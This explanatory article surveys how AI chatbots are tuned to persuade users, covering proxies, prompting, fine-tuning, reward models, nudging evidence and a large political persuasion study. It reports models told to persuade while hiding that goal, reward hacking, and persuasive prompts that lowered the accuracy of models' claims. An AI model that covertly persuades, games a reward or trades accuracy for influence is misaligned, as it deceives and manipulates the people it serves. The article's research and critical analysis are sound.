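# Optimising AI models to influence users: prompting, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and the line with manipulation

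## How influence on users becomes a training goal

Companies, political campaigns and researchers can adjust an AI language model so that the people who talk to it are more likely to change an opinion, buy something, give money or come back the next day. They use the same methods that make chatbots polite and useful, but with a different goal. Designers have built technology to change attitudes and behaviour for decades, from fitness apps to shopping websites, and psychologists have studied persuasion between people for even longer. Unlike a fitness app, a language model writes a new message for each person and can answer objections, and its owner can retrain it on a record of which messages worked.

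An online furniture shop might have a chatbot that answers questions about sizes, fabrics and delivery, and whose owner wants it to sell more sofas. First, the owner chooses the outcome to improve, in this case sales. Second, because sales are slow and rare, the owner picks a proxy, an easier measure that tends to go with sales, such as clicks on the "add to cart" button. Third, the owner changes the model so that its replies do better on the proxy. Fourth, the owner gives the new version to some visitors and the old version to others, and compares the two groups. If the new version does better, it replaces the old one and the process starts again.

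The replies this loop produces can influence a customer in different ways. Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does through communication, as when the chatbot explains that a sofa has a hardwood frame. A nudge changes how options are presented in order to shift behaviour, without forbidding any option or much altering its cost, as when the chatbot lists the more expensive sofa first. Philosophers dispute the exact definition of manipulation, but here it means influence that works by deceiving people, exploiting their weaknesses or bypassing their judgement, as when the chatbot falsely claims that only one sofa is left.

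### Outcomes and proxies

A model's owner might want to influence users' attitudes, actions or engagement. An attitude is what a person thinks or feels about something, and researchers usually measure it by asking the person before and after a conversation. An action is something the person does, such as making a purchase, a donation or a signature. Engagement is how much the person uses the product, which companies measure by replies, session length or return visits. A gain in one of these does not guarantee a gain in another.

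In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers pick a book from a catalogue, using either an ordinary search page or a chatbot. Afterwards each reader could keep the book or take a dollar instead. Readers who used the chatbot rated the experience more highly than those who used the search page, but they were no more confident that the book suited them, and they kept it about as often.

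Meta wanted to train a tool that suggests alternative wordings to advertisers on Facebook. The company was mainly interested in purchases, but *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) explains that purchases per view were too sparse and noisy to train on. The team instead used the click-through rate, the share of views that end in a click.

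A proxy measure can overstate how much an agent improves the outcome that matters to the seller. *SPAR* (2026) tested a sales agent live on the Chinese wholesale marketplace 1688, with over 30,000 merchants in each group. Compared with a plainly prompted agent, the improved agent raised the share of merchants who reached "high intent" during the sales process by 35.8%. It raised completed transactions within seven days by 15.8%, less than half as much.

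### Four places to adjust the model

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next in a piece of text. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The probabilities depend on billions of numbers called weights, which developers first set by training the model to predict vast amounts of existing text. After this stage the model can continue text, but it is not yet an assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a model that continued "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush's name, followed by text about the governor of Florida and an act on internet gambling. Developers turn such a model into an assistant through post-training, which is all the training after this first stage.

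An owner who wants more sales can use system prompts or best-of-N selection without changing the model's weights, or can change the weights through supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the software places before anything the customer writes. A furniture shop might add a line about recommending the sofas with the highest margin. This takes a minute and can work very well. Salvi and colleagues marked a random fifth of the books in their study as sponsored and ran the chatbot on five of the leading models of the time. When the chatbot only listed sponsored books first and described them neutrally, 26.8% of readers chose one. When the researchers used the same models without retraining them, but instructed them to push the sponsored books, 61.2% did.

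Supervised fine-tuning continues the original prediction training on chosen examples. For the sofa shop, these would be transcripts of good salespeople, and training adjusts the weights until the model gives high probability to what the salesperson wrote at each point. Developers normally don't train the model to predict the customer's lines, since the aim is to imitate the seller. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) describes a commercial version, a sales chatbot called Javo that started as an openly available model and was fine-tuned on 1.65 million examples of sellers' replies. Tannenbaum runs the company that sells Javo, so the results call for scepticism, but the training method is typical. Imitation is limited because the examples show what a salesperson wrote, but not which of two possible replies would have sold more.

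A reward model supplies that information by scoring how well a reply should do at the chosen goal. It is a second model, often a language model with a small added part that outputs the score as a single number. Developers train it on pairs of texts in which one beat the other. Meta had many such pairs because advertisers had long tested several wordings of an ad with the same image and audience. For each pair, Jiang and colleagues marked the wording with the higher click-through rate as the winner. They also tried training on the click-through rates directly, but the resulting model was worse at ranking similar texts.

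The usual link between scores and wins is the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two texts, and σ is the logistic function, which converts any number to one between 0 and 1. Suppose the reward model gives one sofa pitch 1.2 and another 0.2. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the first pitch should win 73% of comparisons. Scores of 5.2 and 4.2 would give the same result, because only the difference matters. Training adjusts the reward model's weights to make the observed winners more probable, with a penalty for each pair of −log σ(r_winner − r_loser). With a difference of 1, the penalty is 0.31 if the higher-scored pitch won and 1.31 if it lost, and the penalty for a wrong prediction grows as the difference increases.

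Conversations give messier pairs than ads do. To train Javo, Tannenbaum took 190,000 pairs of sellers' replies from matching points in conversations. The preferred reply in each pair came before some progress towards a purchase, such as a booking, and the other came before the customer stalled or left. Javo's training used these pairs directly, without a separate reward model. A keen buyer may go on to buy whatever the seller writes, so some of the preferred replies probably had no effect on the outcome.

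The shop can also use a reward model without changing the chatbot's weights. In best-of-N selection, the chatbot drafts N replies to the customer, the reward model scores them, and the software sends the one with the highest score. Sixteen drafts take roughly sixteen times as much computation to generate as one. A large enough set of drafts will also include some that the reward model overrates, and picking the highest score selects for them. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) demonstrates this with school mathematics problems, where right answers are easy to check. As N grew, the score of the chosen answer kept rising, while accuracy rose to a peak and then fell. If developers then fine-tune the chatbot on the winning drafts, the technique is called rejection sampling, and the weights do change.

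Reinforcement learning builds the preference for high-scoring replies into the chatbot itself. The model writes replies to sample conversations, the reward model scores them, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the high scorers more probable, and the cycle repeats. The standard goal is to find the model π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

In this expression, x is the conversation so far and y is a reply that π generates. r(x, y) is the reward model's score for that reply, and E is the average over many conversations and replies. π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage of training. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π's probabilities have moved from those of π_ref; it is zero when the two are identical. β sets how strongly the expression penalises this divergence.

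Lambert shows that the best possible π multiplies each reply's original probability by e^(r/β), then rescales the results so that they sum to one. If the original model was equally likely to write either of the two pitches, which scored 1.2 and 0.2, then at β = 1 the trained model writes the higher-scoring pitch about 2.7 times as often as the other. At β = 0.1 it writes it about 22,000 times as often, or almost always. The penalty is needed because a reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data. Without the penalty, training tends to find odd replies that score well but don't sell anything, which researchers call reward hacking. Meta's team also added a penalty for length, because their model tended to write ads that were too long.

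### Testing the new version on users

The loop ends with an A/B test, a live experiment that randomly assigns users to different versions of a product. The control group gets the old version, or no chatbot at all, and its behaviour shows what would have happened anyway. Meta randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either its reinforcement-learned model or one that had received only supervised fine-tuning. Over ten weeks, advertisers with the reinforcement-learned model had click-through rates 6.7% higher. The gain in clicks was real, but the test measured the same proxy used in training, so it doesn't show whether purchases also rose.

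Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, studied a chatbot much like the sofa shop's. In autumn 2023, a large cross-border shopping platform tried it on 44,614 customers who had a question before buying. The chatbot raised the share who bought something from about 6% to about 7.3%, an increase of 1.31 percentage points, or 21.7% of the original share. Average spending rose by 27 cents per customer, which can be reported as either 16.3% or about 0.03 standard deviations. The standard deviation, which measures how widely individual values scatter around their average, was $9.75 because most people bought nothing and a few bought a lot.

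Customers in the control group got an automatic message that no service was available, so the 16.3% compares the chatbot with no help. In a further comparison, the chatbot did about as well as human agents.

Tannenbaum's trial of Javo on 100 websites had two control groups, one with no chatbot and one with a general-purpose model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, under the same basic instructions. The share of visitors who wrote to the chatbot was practically identical, at 8.07% for Javo and 8.06% for GPT-5.2, because people decided to write before either model had produced a word. Among those who wrote, the rate of orders, bookings and sales leads was 21.6% higher with Javo, a difference that an owner who tracked only the number of chats would have missed. The revenue figures are harder to believe. Javo brought in 10.0% more revenue per visitor than no chatbot and 16.9% more than GPT-5.2, which implies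 that GPT-5.2 brought in about 6% less than no chatbot. That is possible but odd, and Tannenbaum claims no independent statistical review.

Sales figures also cannot distinguish customers who learned something useful from those who gave in to pressure. Fang and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right, because the platform withheld the transcripts to protect customers' privacy and its own confidential information. They did find that customers with the chatbot did not return noticeably more of their purchases than those without it, and if anything left better ratings.

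## Techniques from persuasion research and nudging

Before the sofa shop's owner can write a system prompt or pick training examples, someone has to decide what a persuasive reply looks like. Designers mostly borrow techniques from psychology and behavioural economics, where researchers had named and tested dozens of them long before chatbots could hold a conversation. A model trained with reinforcement learning can also learn these techniques without anyone naming them, if they earn a high reward.

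### Cialdini's principles and the two routes to persuasion

The best-known list of persuasion principles comes from Robert Cialdini, a social psychologist who studied people who persuade for a living, such as salespeople and fundraisers. His 1984 book *Influence* had six, and he later added a seventh, unity. The usability expert Jakob Nielsen, in *Cialdini’s 7 Influencing Principles*, describes them as mental shortcuts. People don't have time to think through every choice, so they look up when a crowd is looking up and check an expert's claims less carefully.

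| Principle | Proposed mechanism | In a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | People feel they should return a favour | "I've made you a free floor plan. Shall I reserve the sofa?" |
| Commitment and consistency | People want to act in line with what they have said | "You told me comfort matters most, so the deeper seat makes sense." |
| Social proof | People who are unsure copy others | "Most customers with a small flat take the two-seater." |
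| Authority | People trust experts | "Furniture restorers recommend hardwood frames." |
| Liking | People agree more easily with someone they like | "Great choice of rug, by the way." |
| Scarcity | Things seem more valuable when they may run out | "We have two left in green." |
| Unity | People favour members of their own group | "We're a Leeds family business too." |

All of these lines could be true. If the shop really has two green sofas left, a customer who wants one is better off knowing.

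The elaboration likelihood model, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the 1980s, predicts when such cues will matter. "Elaboration" is their word for how much someone thinks about a message. People who take the central route weigh the arguments, so whether they are persuaded depends on how good the arguments are. People who take the peripheral route rely on cues, such as the speaker's job title or the number of arguments. People take the central route when they have the motivation and the ability to think the matter through.

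In a 1981 experiment with Rachel Goldman, Petty and Cacioppo told students about a proposal for a compulsory final exam at their university. Argument quality mattered most when the exam was due soon enough to affect the students, while the supposed expertise of the source mattered more when the exam was ten years away.

The model also predicts that attitudes formed through the central route last longer and resist counter-arguments better. The same reply can persuade by either route. For example, a chatbot's list of eleven facts about a sofa helps a customer who checks them, but may simply impress one who doesn't.

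### Getting people to act

People often agree with a message and then do nothing, which researchers call the intention–behaviour gap. One remedy is the implementation intention, a plan of the form "if this happens, I will do that", which the psychologist Peter Gollwitzer introduced. Deciding in advance ties the action to a cue, so the person doesn't have to remember it or decide again. A charity's chatbot might ask, "Will you fill in the form after dinner tonight?"

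Commitment escalation starts with a small request and follows it with a larger one. A chatbot using this technique asks someone to sign a petition first and to donate five dollars afterwards. Someone who has signed may start to see themselves as a supporter, and refusing to donate would then feel inconsistent. Fundraisers also use the reverse order, asking for far too much and then "settling" for less. The smaller request looks like a concession, and people feel they should make one in return.

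A chatbot that uses identity labelling describes the action as part of who the person is, in the hope that they will live up to the description. It might say, "You're clearly someone who looks out for your neighbours." One that uses anticipated regret asks people to imagine how they would feel later if they did nothing, which makes inaction less appealing. It might ask, "If your side lost by fifty votes, would you wish you had voted?" Researchers have begun to test several of these techniques in conversations with AI.

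### Nudges

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised nudging in their 2008 book *Nudge*. They call the way options are presented "choice architecture", which includes the order of the options, their descriptions and the default if nobody chooses. Putting fruit at eye level is a nudge, but banning junk food isn't, because a nudge has to be easy to avoid.

*The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021) sorts nudges into three groups. One group, information nudges, changes how people learn about the options. Framing is an example: a chatbot might describe a $900 sofa as costing 49 cents a day over five years, which makes the price feel small. Another example is comparison with other people. In a trial with more than 600,000 American households, letters comparing each household's energy use with its neighbours' cut consumption by an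 average of 2%.

Structure nudges change the arrangement of the options or the way people choose. The most famous is the default, the option people get if they do nothing, as in "I've added the five-year warranty, just tell me if you don't want it." Defaults save effort, and people may also read them as advice. European countries that register everyone as an organ donor by default have registration rates nearly 60 percentage points higher than countries that ask people to sign up. But many of those registered by default may never have thought about it, so their registration is weaker evidence of what they want than signing up would be.

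Assistance nudges help people do what they already meant to do. A reminder such as "The green sofa is still in your basket" brings a forgotten intention back to mind. Commitment devices let people bind themselves in advance. In the American programme Save More Tomorrow, employees agreed to put part of their future pay rises into a pension, and their average saving rate rose from 3.5% to 13.6% of pay.

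*Emotion Beyond Bias*, a 2026 review of research on self-regulation, reports that people were about as susceptible to nudges when they thought carefully as when they decided automatically. Telling them about the nudge made no difference, but whether they already wanted the option did. This is evidence against the usual explanation that nudges act on fast, automatic thinking.

### Fogg's behaviour model

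In the 1990s, the Stanford psychologist B. J. Fogg began studying how computers persuade people, and he built a research programme called persuasive technology. He argued that a computer can influence people as a tool that makes a task easier, as a medium that gives them an experience, or as a social actor that they treat somewhat like a person. Chatbots are clear examples of social actors, but people responded socially even to the computers of the 1990s. Fogg and his colleague Clifford Nass found that users returned favours to a computer that had helped them.

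In Fogg's behaviour model, a person acts only when motivation, ability and a prompt coincide. Ability is how little time, money and effort the action takes at that moment. A prompt here is a signal to act now, such as a notification, not the text people type into a language model. Motivation and ability can partly make up for each other, so a keen customer will fill in a long form, and a lukewarm one may still press a button.

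Suppose a customer loves a sofa but stops at the checkout because it may not fit through the front door. The customer's problem is ability, so the chatbot should ask how wide the door is, since more praise for the sofa won't help. The behaviour model has no units for motivation or ability, so it is more useful for finding what is missing than for predicting how many people will buy. Designers can also let algorithms decide when to prompt users.

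### How strong nudges are

Mertens and colleagues pooled 447 measured effects of nudging from 212 publications. The average effect was a Cohen's d of 0.43, meaning that the nudged and control groups differed by 0.43 standard deviations. If the outcomes follow a bell curve, the average nudged person scored higher than about 67% of the control group.

That average is based on published studies, and studies that find no effect often go unpublished. Small studies give noisy results, so if mainly the successful ones are published, they will show unusually large effects. Mertens and colleagues found this pattern in their own data. They calculated that moderate publication bias would lower the average to 0.31 and severe bias would lower it to 0.08, but they thought the evidence for severe bias was only partial and kept 0.43 as their main estimate.

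Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the same data. They combined several statistical models of how results get published, giving more weight to those that fitted the data better. The estimated average effect fell to 0.04, which would put the average nudged person ahead of about 52% of the control group.

| Type of nudge | Average d, uncorrected | Average d, corrected by Maier and colleagues |
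|---|---|---|
| All nudges | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| Information | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Structure (includes defaults) | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| Assistance | 0.22 | 0.01 |

The title of the reanalysis is accurate but easy to misread. For all nudges together, the data fitted "no average effect" and "some average effect" about equally well. The data favoured no average effect by about 34 to 1 for information nudges and 9 to 1 for assistance nudges, but did not clearly favour either hypothesis for structure nudges. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, tried three other corrections and found average effects between −0.01 and 0.08. They also stressed how much the effects of nudges vary, and named defaults as one of the few exceptions to their pessimism.

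Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects that the corrections assume true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. Since 91% of the published estimates are positive, a curve centred near zero implies many unseen negative results. Researchers may have hidden them, or most nudges may do very little and a few a lot, which would produce the same pattern. The post calculates that the positive effects alone average 0.26 or 0.44, depending on the model. These averages are less impressive than they sound, because the positive half of any spread-out curve has a positive average, and a designer doesn't know in advance which half a new nudge will fall in.

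Its point about variety is stronger, since the owner of a sofa shop could probably learn little from an average of results on portion sizes, pension letters and organ donor forms. The largest effect in the collection, a d of 3.08, came from a cafeteria that served bigger portions on some days. Everyone who cleared their plate got the same score for the main dish, which shrank the standard deviation and inflated d. The effect on calories in the whole meal was about 0.80.

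Government "nudge units" keep records of their failed trials, which can help researchers avoid publication bias. DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, obtained every trial that two large American units had run, and analysed 126 of them, covering 23 million people. On average, a nudge raised the share of people who did the desired thing by 1.4 percentage points, an 8.0% increase over the control group's rate. In comparable trials from academic journals, the average increase was 8.7 points, or 33.4%.

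The size of the trials explains much of the gap. In an earlier version of the paper, DellaVigna and Linos (2020) reported that a typical nudge reached 484 people in the journal trials and 10,006 in the nudge units' trials. A typical journal trial could reliably detect only effects of 6.3 percentage points or more. By the usual formulas, its measured effect had to reach about 4.4 points to be statistically significant, meaning too large to attribute easily to chance. A nudge with a true effect of 1.4 points would reach that threshold only if chance roughly tripled the measured effect. They also estimated that only about one in ten academic trials without a significant result is published. The final paper attributes about 70% of the gap to this selective publication combined with small samples.

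Most of the rest comes from differences between the nudges. Academics more often met people in person or changed how the choice worked, while the units mostly sent letters and emails and almost never changed a default. So 1.4 points may understate what the strongest nudges can do. It may also slightly overstate the effect of the kind the units ran. In *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2024) found statistical signs that the units' data were also missing some results where nudges backfired, though they call the evidence suggestive rather than conclusive.

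An owner who adds a reminder or rewords a message should expect a gain much closer to 1.4 percentage points than to 8.7. A gain that small can be worthwhile when the message costs almost nothing, but it is hard to detect. The units' control groups averaged 17.2%, and an A/B test needs about 12,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from that level to 18.6%.

### Boosting

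Boosting is the main alternative to nudging. It teaches people a skill they can use to choose for themselves, rather than rearranging the options. The psychologist Ralph Hertwig and the philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff set out the contrast in 2017.

A standard example of a boost is teaching people to interpret medical tests by counting people instead of using percentages. Suppose 1% of people have a disease, and a test catches 90% of cases but also gives a false alarm to 9% of healthy people. Many people wrongly conclude that a positive result means they are probably ill. Out of 1,000 people, 10 are ill and 9 of those test positive, but so do about 89 of the 990 healthy people, so only 9 of the roughly 98 people who test positive are ill. Someone who has learned this method can apply it to the next test without help.

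The sofa shop's chatbot could likewise teach customers how to tell a solid frame from a flimsy one. That knowledge would also help customers in a competitor's shop, so the owner has little reason to pay for teaching it. Boosts also require time and attention from customers, unlike defaults.

In principle, a skill should outlast the conversation in which someone learned it. The effects of some nudges fade. *Emotion Beyond Bias* reports that the savings from home energy letters shrink by 10 to 20% a year once the letters stop. But there is no good evidence yet that boosts have larger effects overall. *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, including Hertwig, 2025) pooled 269 meta-analyses of incentives, nudges and boosts. The average effect across all three was 0.173 before correction for publication bias and 0.063 after it.

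### What a conversation adds

Almost all of this evidence comes from letters, forms, menus and web pages, which can't reply. A customer who thinks a sofa is too expensive can ignore a web page's "bestseller" badge, but a chatbot can ask about their budget, then offer a cheaper fabric or explain why the frame will last. In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, readers chose sponsored books more than twice as often when the chatbot argued for them as when it just listed them first.

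A model can change its wording for each customer, so a customer who ignores social proof may get an appeal to authority in the next message. A nudge unit has to write and send each version of a letter it wants to compare, whereas a chatbot continually produces new versions and logs what happens next. This variation also makes the chatbot harder to inspect, because no two customers see quite the same thing.

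The chatbot also chooses which options to mention. If the shop sells forty sofas and the chatbot mentions three, the rest are still on the website, so by Thaler and Sunstein's definition the owner hasn't forbidden any options. But a customer who relies on the chatbot may never learn that a cheaper sofa exists, whereas a customer offered a preselected warranty at least has a box to untick.

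## Prompting, fine-tuning and reward models compared

Meta measured clicks on ads, Tannenbaum measured orders on shopping sites, and Salvi and colleagues measured choices of books. They also studied different groups of people, so their results can't show which way of adjusting a model works best. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues compared most of the methods in a single study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025). They varied a model's prompt, its training, its size and the personal data it received, and measured how far each version moved people's opinions on British politics. The study covers 76,977 responses from 42,357 people, who talked with 19 models about 707 political positions.

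### How the experiments worked

The participants were UK adults who take paid surveys on the website Prolific. Each saw one position, for example that the UK should reach net zero carbon emissions by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more. They rated from 0 to 100 how much they supported it, how much they agreed it was a bad idea and how much they agreed it would have good consequences. The researchers reversed the "bad idea" rating and averaged the three to get an attitude score. Participants then chatted with a model for two to ten turns and answered the same questions again. Chats averaged seven turns and nine minutes, although participants could stop after two turns and still be paid.

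The model was instructed to persuade the person to adopt the position without revealing that goal. If the person already agreed, the model had to make them agree more strongly.

People sometimes change their answers just because someone asks twice, so the researchers needed a control group. Most people in the control group chatted with an AI model about a topic such as cats, office work or paper books, and a few read a non-political text instead. The effect of a persuasive chat is the average attitude score after it minus the average score in the control group, adjusted for where people started. If people ended at 68 after persuasive chats and at 60 after chats about cats, the effect would be 8 points. Many small shifts can produce that average, so it would not mean that 8% of people had changed sides.

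The researchers ran three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025. The first compared prompts and model sizes. It also supplied training data for the second, which tested fine-tuning and reward models. The third focused on the strongest commercial models of the time.

### Prompts

In each persuasive chat, the researchers gave the model one of eight prompts at random. The basic prompt only told it to be as persuasive as it could. Six others each described a strategy from research on persuasion, and the last described several strategies and let the model choose. The effects below are averages across the experiments, and the counts of factual claims come from the third experiment.

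| Prompt | Main instruction | Effect compared with basic prompt (points) | Factual claims per chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Present new facts and evidence | +2.29 | 21.8 |
| Mixed | Choose among the strategies | +1.37 | 12.4 |
| Debate | Pile up arguments and rebut objections | +1.26 | 12.8 |
| Norms | Show that similar or respected people agree | +0.04 | 12.0 |
| Basic | Be as persuasive as possible | 0 | 4.3 |
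| Storytelling | Tell emotional stories about individuals | −0.02 | 6.9 |
| Moral reframing | Tie the position to the person's moral values | −0.78 | 2.1 |
| Deep canvassing | Ask and listen first, argue later | −1.53 | 2.4 |

The information prompt had an average effect of 10.60 points compared with the control group, and the basic prompt had an effect of 8.34. The norms prompt, which is close to Cialdini's social proof, added no measurable effect.

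Deep canvassing comes from political campaigners, who use it in long doorstep conversations. Its poor result here may be weak evidence of how well it works for them. A chatbot that listens first uses several of its seven turns on questions, and people may care less about being understood by a machine. The storytelling prompt was handicapped by an odd request for "authentic" stories about someone the model had recently spoken to online. Hackenburg and colleagues limit their conclusion to how well current models carry out these strategies.

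The information prompt helped some models more than others. In the third experiment, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had an effect of 15.5 points with the information prompt and 10.5 with the other seven prompts. For the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, the effects were 10.4 and 8.5 points.

### Fine-tuning on successful conversations

For the second experiment, the researchers trained two versions of Llama 3.1, an openly available model from Meta, with 8 billion and 405 billion weights. Both could already hold ordinary conversations.

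The first method was supervised fine-tuning on 9,270 persuasive conversations from the first experiment. To choose them, the researchers left out conversations with the weakest models and predicted each remaining person's final attitude from their starting attitude, the issue and details such as age and politics. They then kept the quarter of conversations in which the person's final attitude exceeded the prediction by the most.

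Fine-tuning on these conversations added only 0.26 points. The data are compatible with anything from a loss of 0.17 to a gain of 0.69, a range that includes zero but not a gain as large as the information prompt's.

The way the conversations were chosen may be part of the reason. Someone can beat the prediction because the model argued well, or because they were careless with the slider the first time. It is impossible to tell which from a single conversation, so in many of the "successful" examples the model was probably no more persuasive than usual. Javo's training data had a similar weakness.

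### Choosing replies with a reward model

The second method also used conversations that failed to persuade. The researchers fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4o as a reward model, using 56,283 conversations from the first experiment. They cut each conversation off at different points and trained the reward model to predict how persuasive the whole conversation would be from the part it had seen. They also trained it to predict the person's next message and their ratings of the chat, which helped keep it from fitting quirks of the training data.

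During live chats, the researchers used the reward model to choose from at least 12 drafts at every turn, a method called best-of-N selection. This is not reinforcement learning, because the persuading model's weights did not change. The experiments therefore can't show how persuasive a model would become if reinforcement learning built the same preferences into it.

The next table gives the effect of each model with and without the reward model. The Llama figures come from the second experiment and the others from the third.

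| Model | Without reward model (points) | With reward model (points) | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 5.93 | 8.97 | 51% |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion weights | 7.64 | 9.76 | 28% |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 8.62 | 8.89 | 3% |
| Grok-3 (from xAI) | 9.05 | 9.66 | 7% |
| GPT-4.5 | 10.51 | 11.78 | 12% |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 11.76 | 12.74 | 8% |

Across the Llama models, including the fine-tuned ones, the reward model added 2.32 points. On commercial models it added nothing in the second experiment and 0.80 points in the third, for an average of 0.63. One likely explanation is that a commercial model's drafts resemble each other, which leaves the reward model little to choose between. Using 20 drafts per turn instead of 12 may have helped in the third experiment.

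With the reward model, the small Llama was about as persuasive as the August 2024 GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with little computing power could build highly persuasive chatbots. But the reward model, which picked every reply, was a specially trained GPT-4o. Anyone copying the method would need a comparable reward model and tens of thousands of conversations with opinions measured before and after.

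The paper's abstract gives the gains as "as much as 51%" for post-training and 27% for prompting, but the difference is smaller in points, at 3.0 and 2.3. The 51% matches the gain for the small Llama in the table, which started from the lowest base. The 27% compares the information prompt with the basic prompt across all the models. For GPT-4.5, prompting had the larger effect. The information prompt beat the other prompts by 5.0 points, while the reward model added 1.3 in the third experiment. An owner who already uses a strong commercial model could probably make it more persuasive with a paragraph of instructions than with a reward model of this kind.

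### Model size and personal data

The researchers measured a model's size by the computation used in its original training. Each tenfold increase was associated with 1.59 more points of persuasion. The smallest model, with half a billion weights, moved people by 1.2 points, while the largest Llama moved them by 8.7 in the same experiment.

Among commercial models, size was a poor predictor of persuasiveness. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two are thought to be the same size. OpenAI had changed the post-training between versions but did not fully disclose how. The researchers estimate that a model trained with 100 times the computation of the largest ones in the study would be only 3.2 points more persuasive. That estimate extends a straight line far beyond the data, and the computation figures for commercial models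 are guesses, so the comparison between the two GPT-4o versions is stronger evidence.

Giving the model personal data added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5 points. In the first experiment, the data were the person's starting score and their written reasons for it. Later versions added details such as age, education and party, and also used them in training. None of these methods added more than one point. Even without the data, the model could respond to what the person wrote during the chat, so every conversation was tailored to some extent. Results from other studies differ on how much personal data helps.

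### Combining the methods, and the effect after a month

To see how persuasive the methods could be together, the researchers used a statistical model to predict the most persuasive combinations. The 500 conversations with the highest predictions had an average effect of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for all conversations. Among people who had initially disagreed with the position, the effect was 26.1 points, compared with 15.2.

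One month after the first experiment, in which each participant had two chats, the researchers asked some participants for their opinions again. GPT-4o's effect had shrunk from 8.8 points to 3.2 for the first chat (36% remained) and from 9.0 to 3.8 for the second (42%). People who had only said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear would have had little reason to keep saying it a month later, so at least part of the change was probably real.

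Some participants had read a 200-word persuasive message by GPT-4o instead of chatting with it. Right afterwards, the chat was 2.9 points more persuasive than the message. A month later, the message still had an effect of 3.0 points, close to the 3.2 points for the first chat. The advantage of conversation seems to have largely faded, though the estimate for the message is imprecise, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 4.5. The follow-up took place before the researchers had built the reward model, so they don't know whether the extra points it produced would last.

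### Information density

Hackenburg and colleagues explain many of these differences by information density, the number of fact-checkable claims a model makes in a conversation. A statement about what a policy would cost counts as a claim, but an appeal to fairness doesn't. They used GPT-4o to count the claims in more than 91,000 persuasive chats. Two professional fact-checkers also counted the claims in a sample of 198 messages, and their average correlated with GPT-4o's counts at 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect match.

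Prompts that produced more claims were usually more persuasive, and each extra claim was associated with about 0.30 more points of persuasion. The correlation was 0.77, but with only eight prompts to compare, the plausible range is 0.09 to 0.99. Across all the study's conditions, information density explained 44% of the variation in how persuasive the chatbots were, and 75% among commercial models. These percentages describe variation between versions of the chatbot, so they don't measure how much information explains why one person changes their mind and another doesn't.

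This evidence is limited because the researchers randomised the prompts, not the number of claims. A model that follows the information prompt may also sound more authoritative or choose better arguments. The number of claims also doesn't fully explain some of the results. In the third experiment, the norms prompt led to almost three times as many claims as the basic prompt but was slightly less persuasive. The reward model led the Llama models to make 1.15 more claims per chat. At 0.30 points per claim, that accounts for about 0.35 of the 2.32 points it added, so the reward model must have favoured something else as well.

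The third experiment's results for each commercial model show the same problem. Each cell lists the average for the other seven prompts, then the figure for the information prompt.

| Model | Claims per chat | Effect (points) | Share of claims rated accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 2.9 → 10.9 | 8.5 → 10.4 | 90% → 84% |
| GPT-4.5 | 8.3 → 22.3 | 10.5 → 15.5 | 82% → 72% |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 9.4 → 27.8 | 11.8 → 15.4 | 78% → 62% |
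| Grok-3 | 13.0 → 35.3 | 9.0 → 11.8 | 73% → 45% |

All four models made more claims and became more persuasive with the information prompt. But Grok-3 made the most claims by far and was much less persuasive than GPT-4.5.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, tested the role of information more directly by removing one element of the conversation at a time. They recruited 2,193 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory, and an AI model tried to talk most of them out of it. The model's arguments worked about as well when the researchers told people in advance that it would try to change their minds, called the exchange a debate, or instructed the model to inform rather than persuade. Only instructing the model to persuade without evidence or reasoning weakened the effect substantially. The model still said the theory was false in that condition, so an AI's verdict alone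 did not produce the full effect.

They also roughly halved the length of the model's replies, and the effect persisted. This suggests that persuasion doesn't depend on the sheer number of claims, since shorter replies should then have been less persuasive. A few facts that answer the person's own reasons probably account for most of the effect, and a long reply is more likely to include them. The experiment was large enough to reliably detect a halving of the effect, but could have missed a smaller drop.

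A single message tailored to the person's beliefs also did about as well as a conversation, but in the political experiments conversations clearly did better at first. The difference may be because the political messages were limited to 200 words and only half used any information about the reader.

### The loss of accuracy

GPT-4o, with access to web search, rated each of the 466,769 claims in the political experiments from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate). Its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of the professional fact-checkers. The researchers counted claims scoring above 50 as accurate, a lenient threshold that 81% of claims passed.

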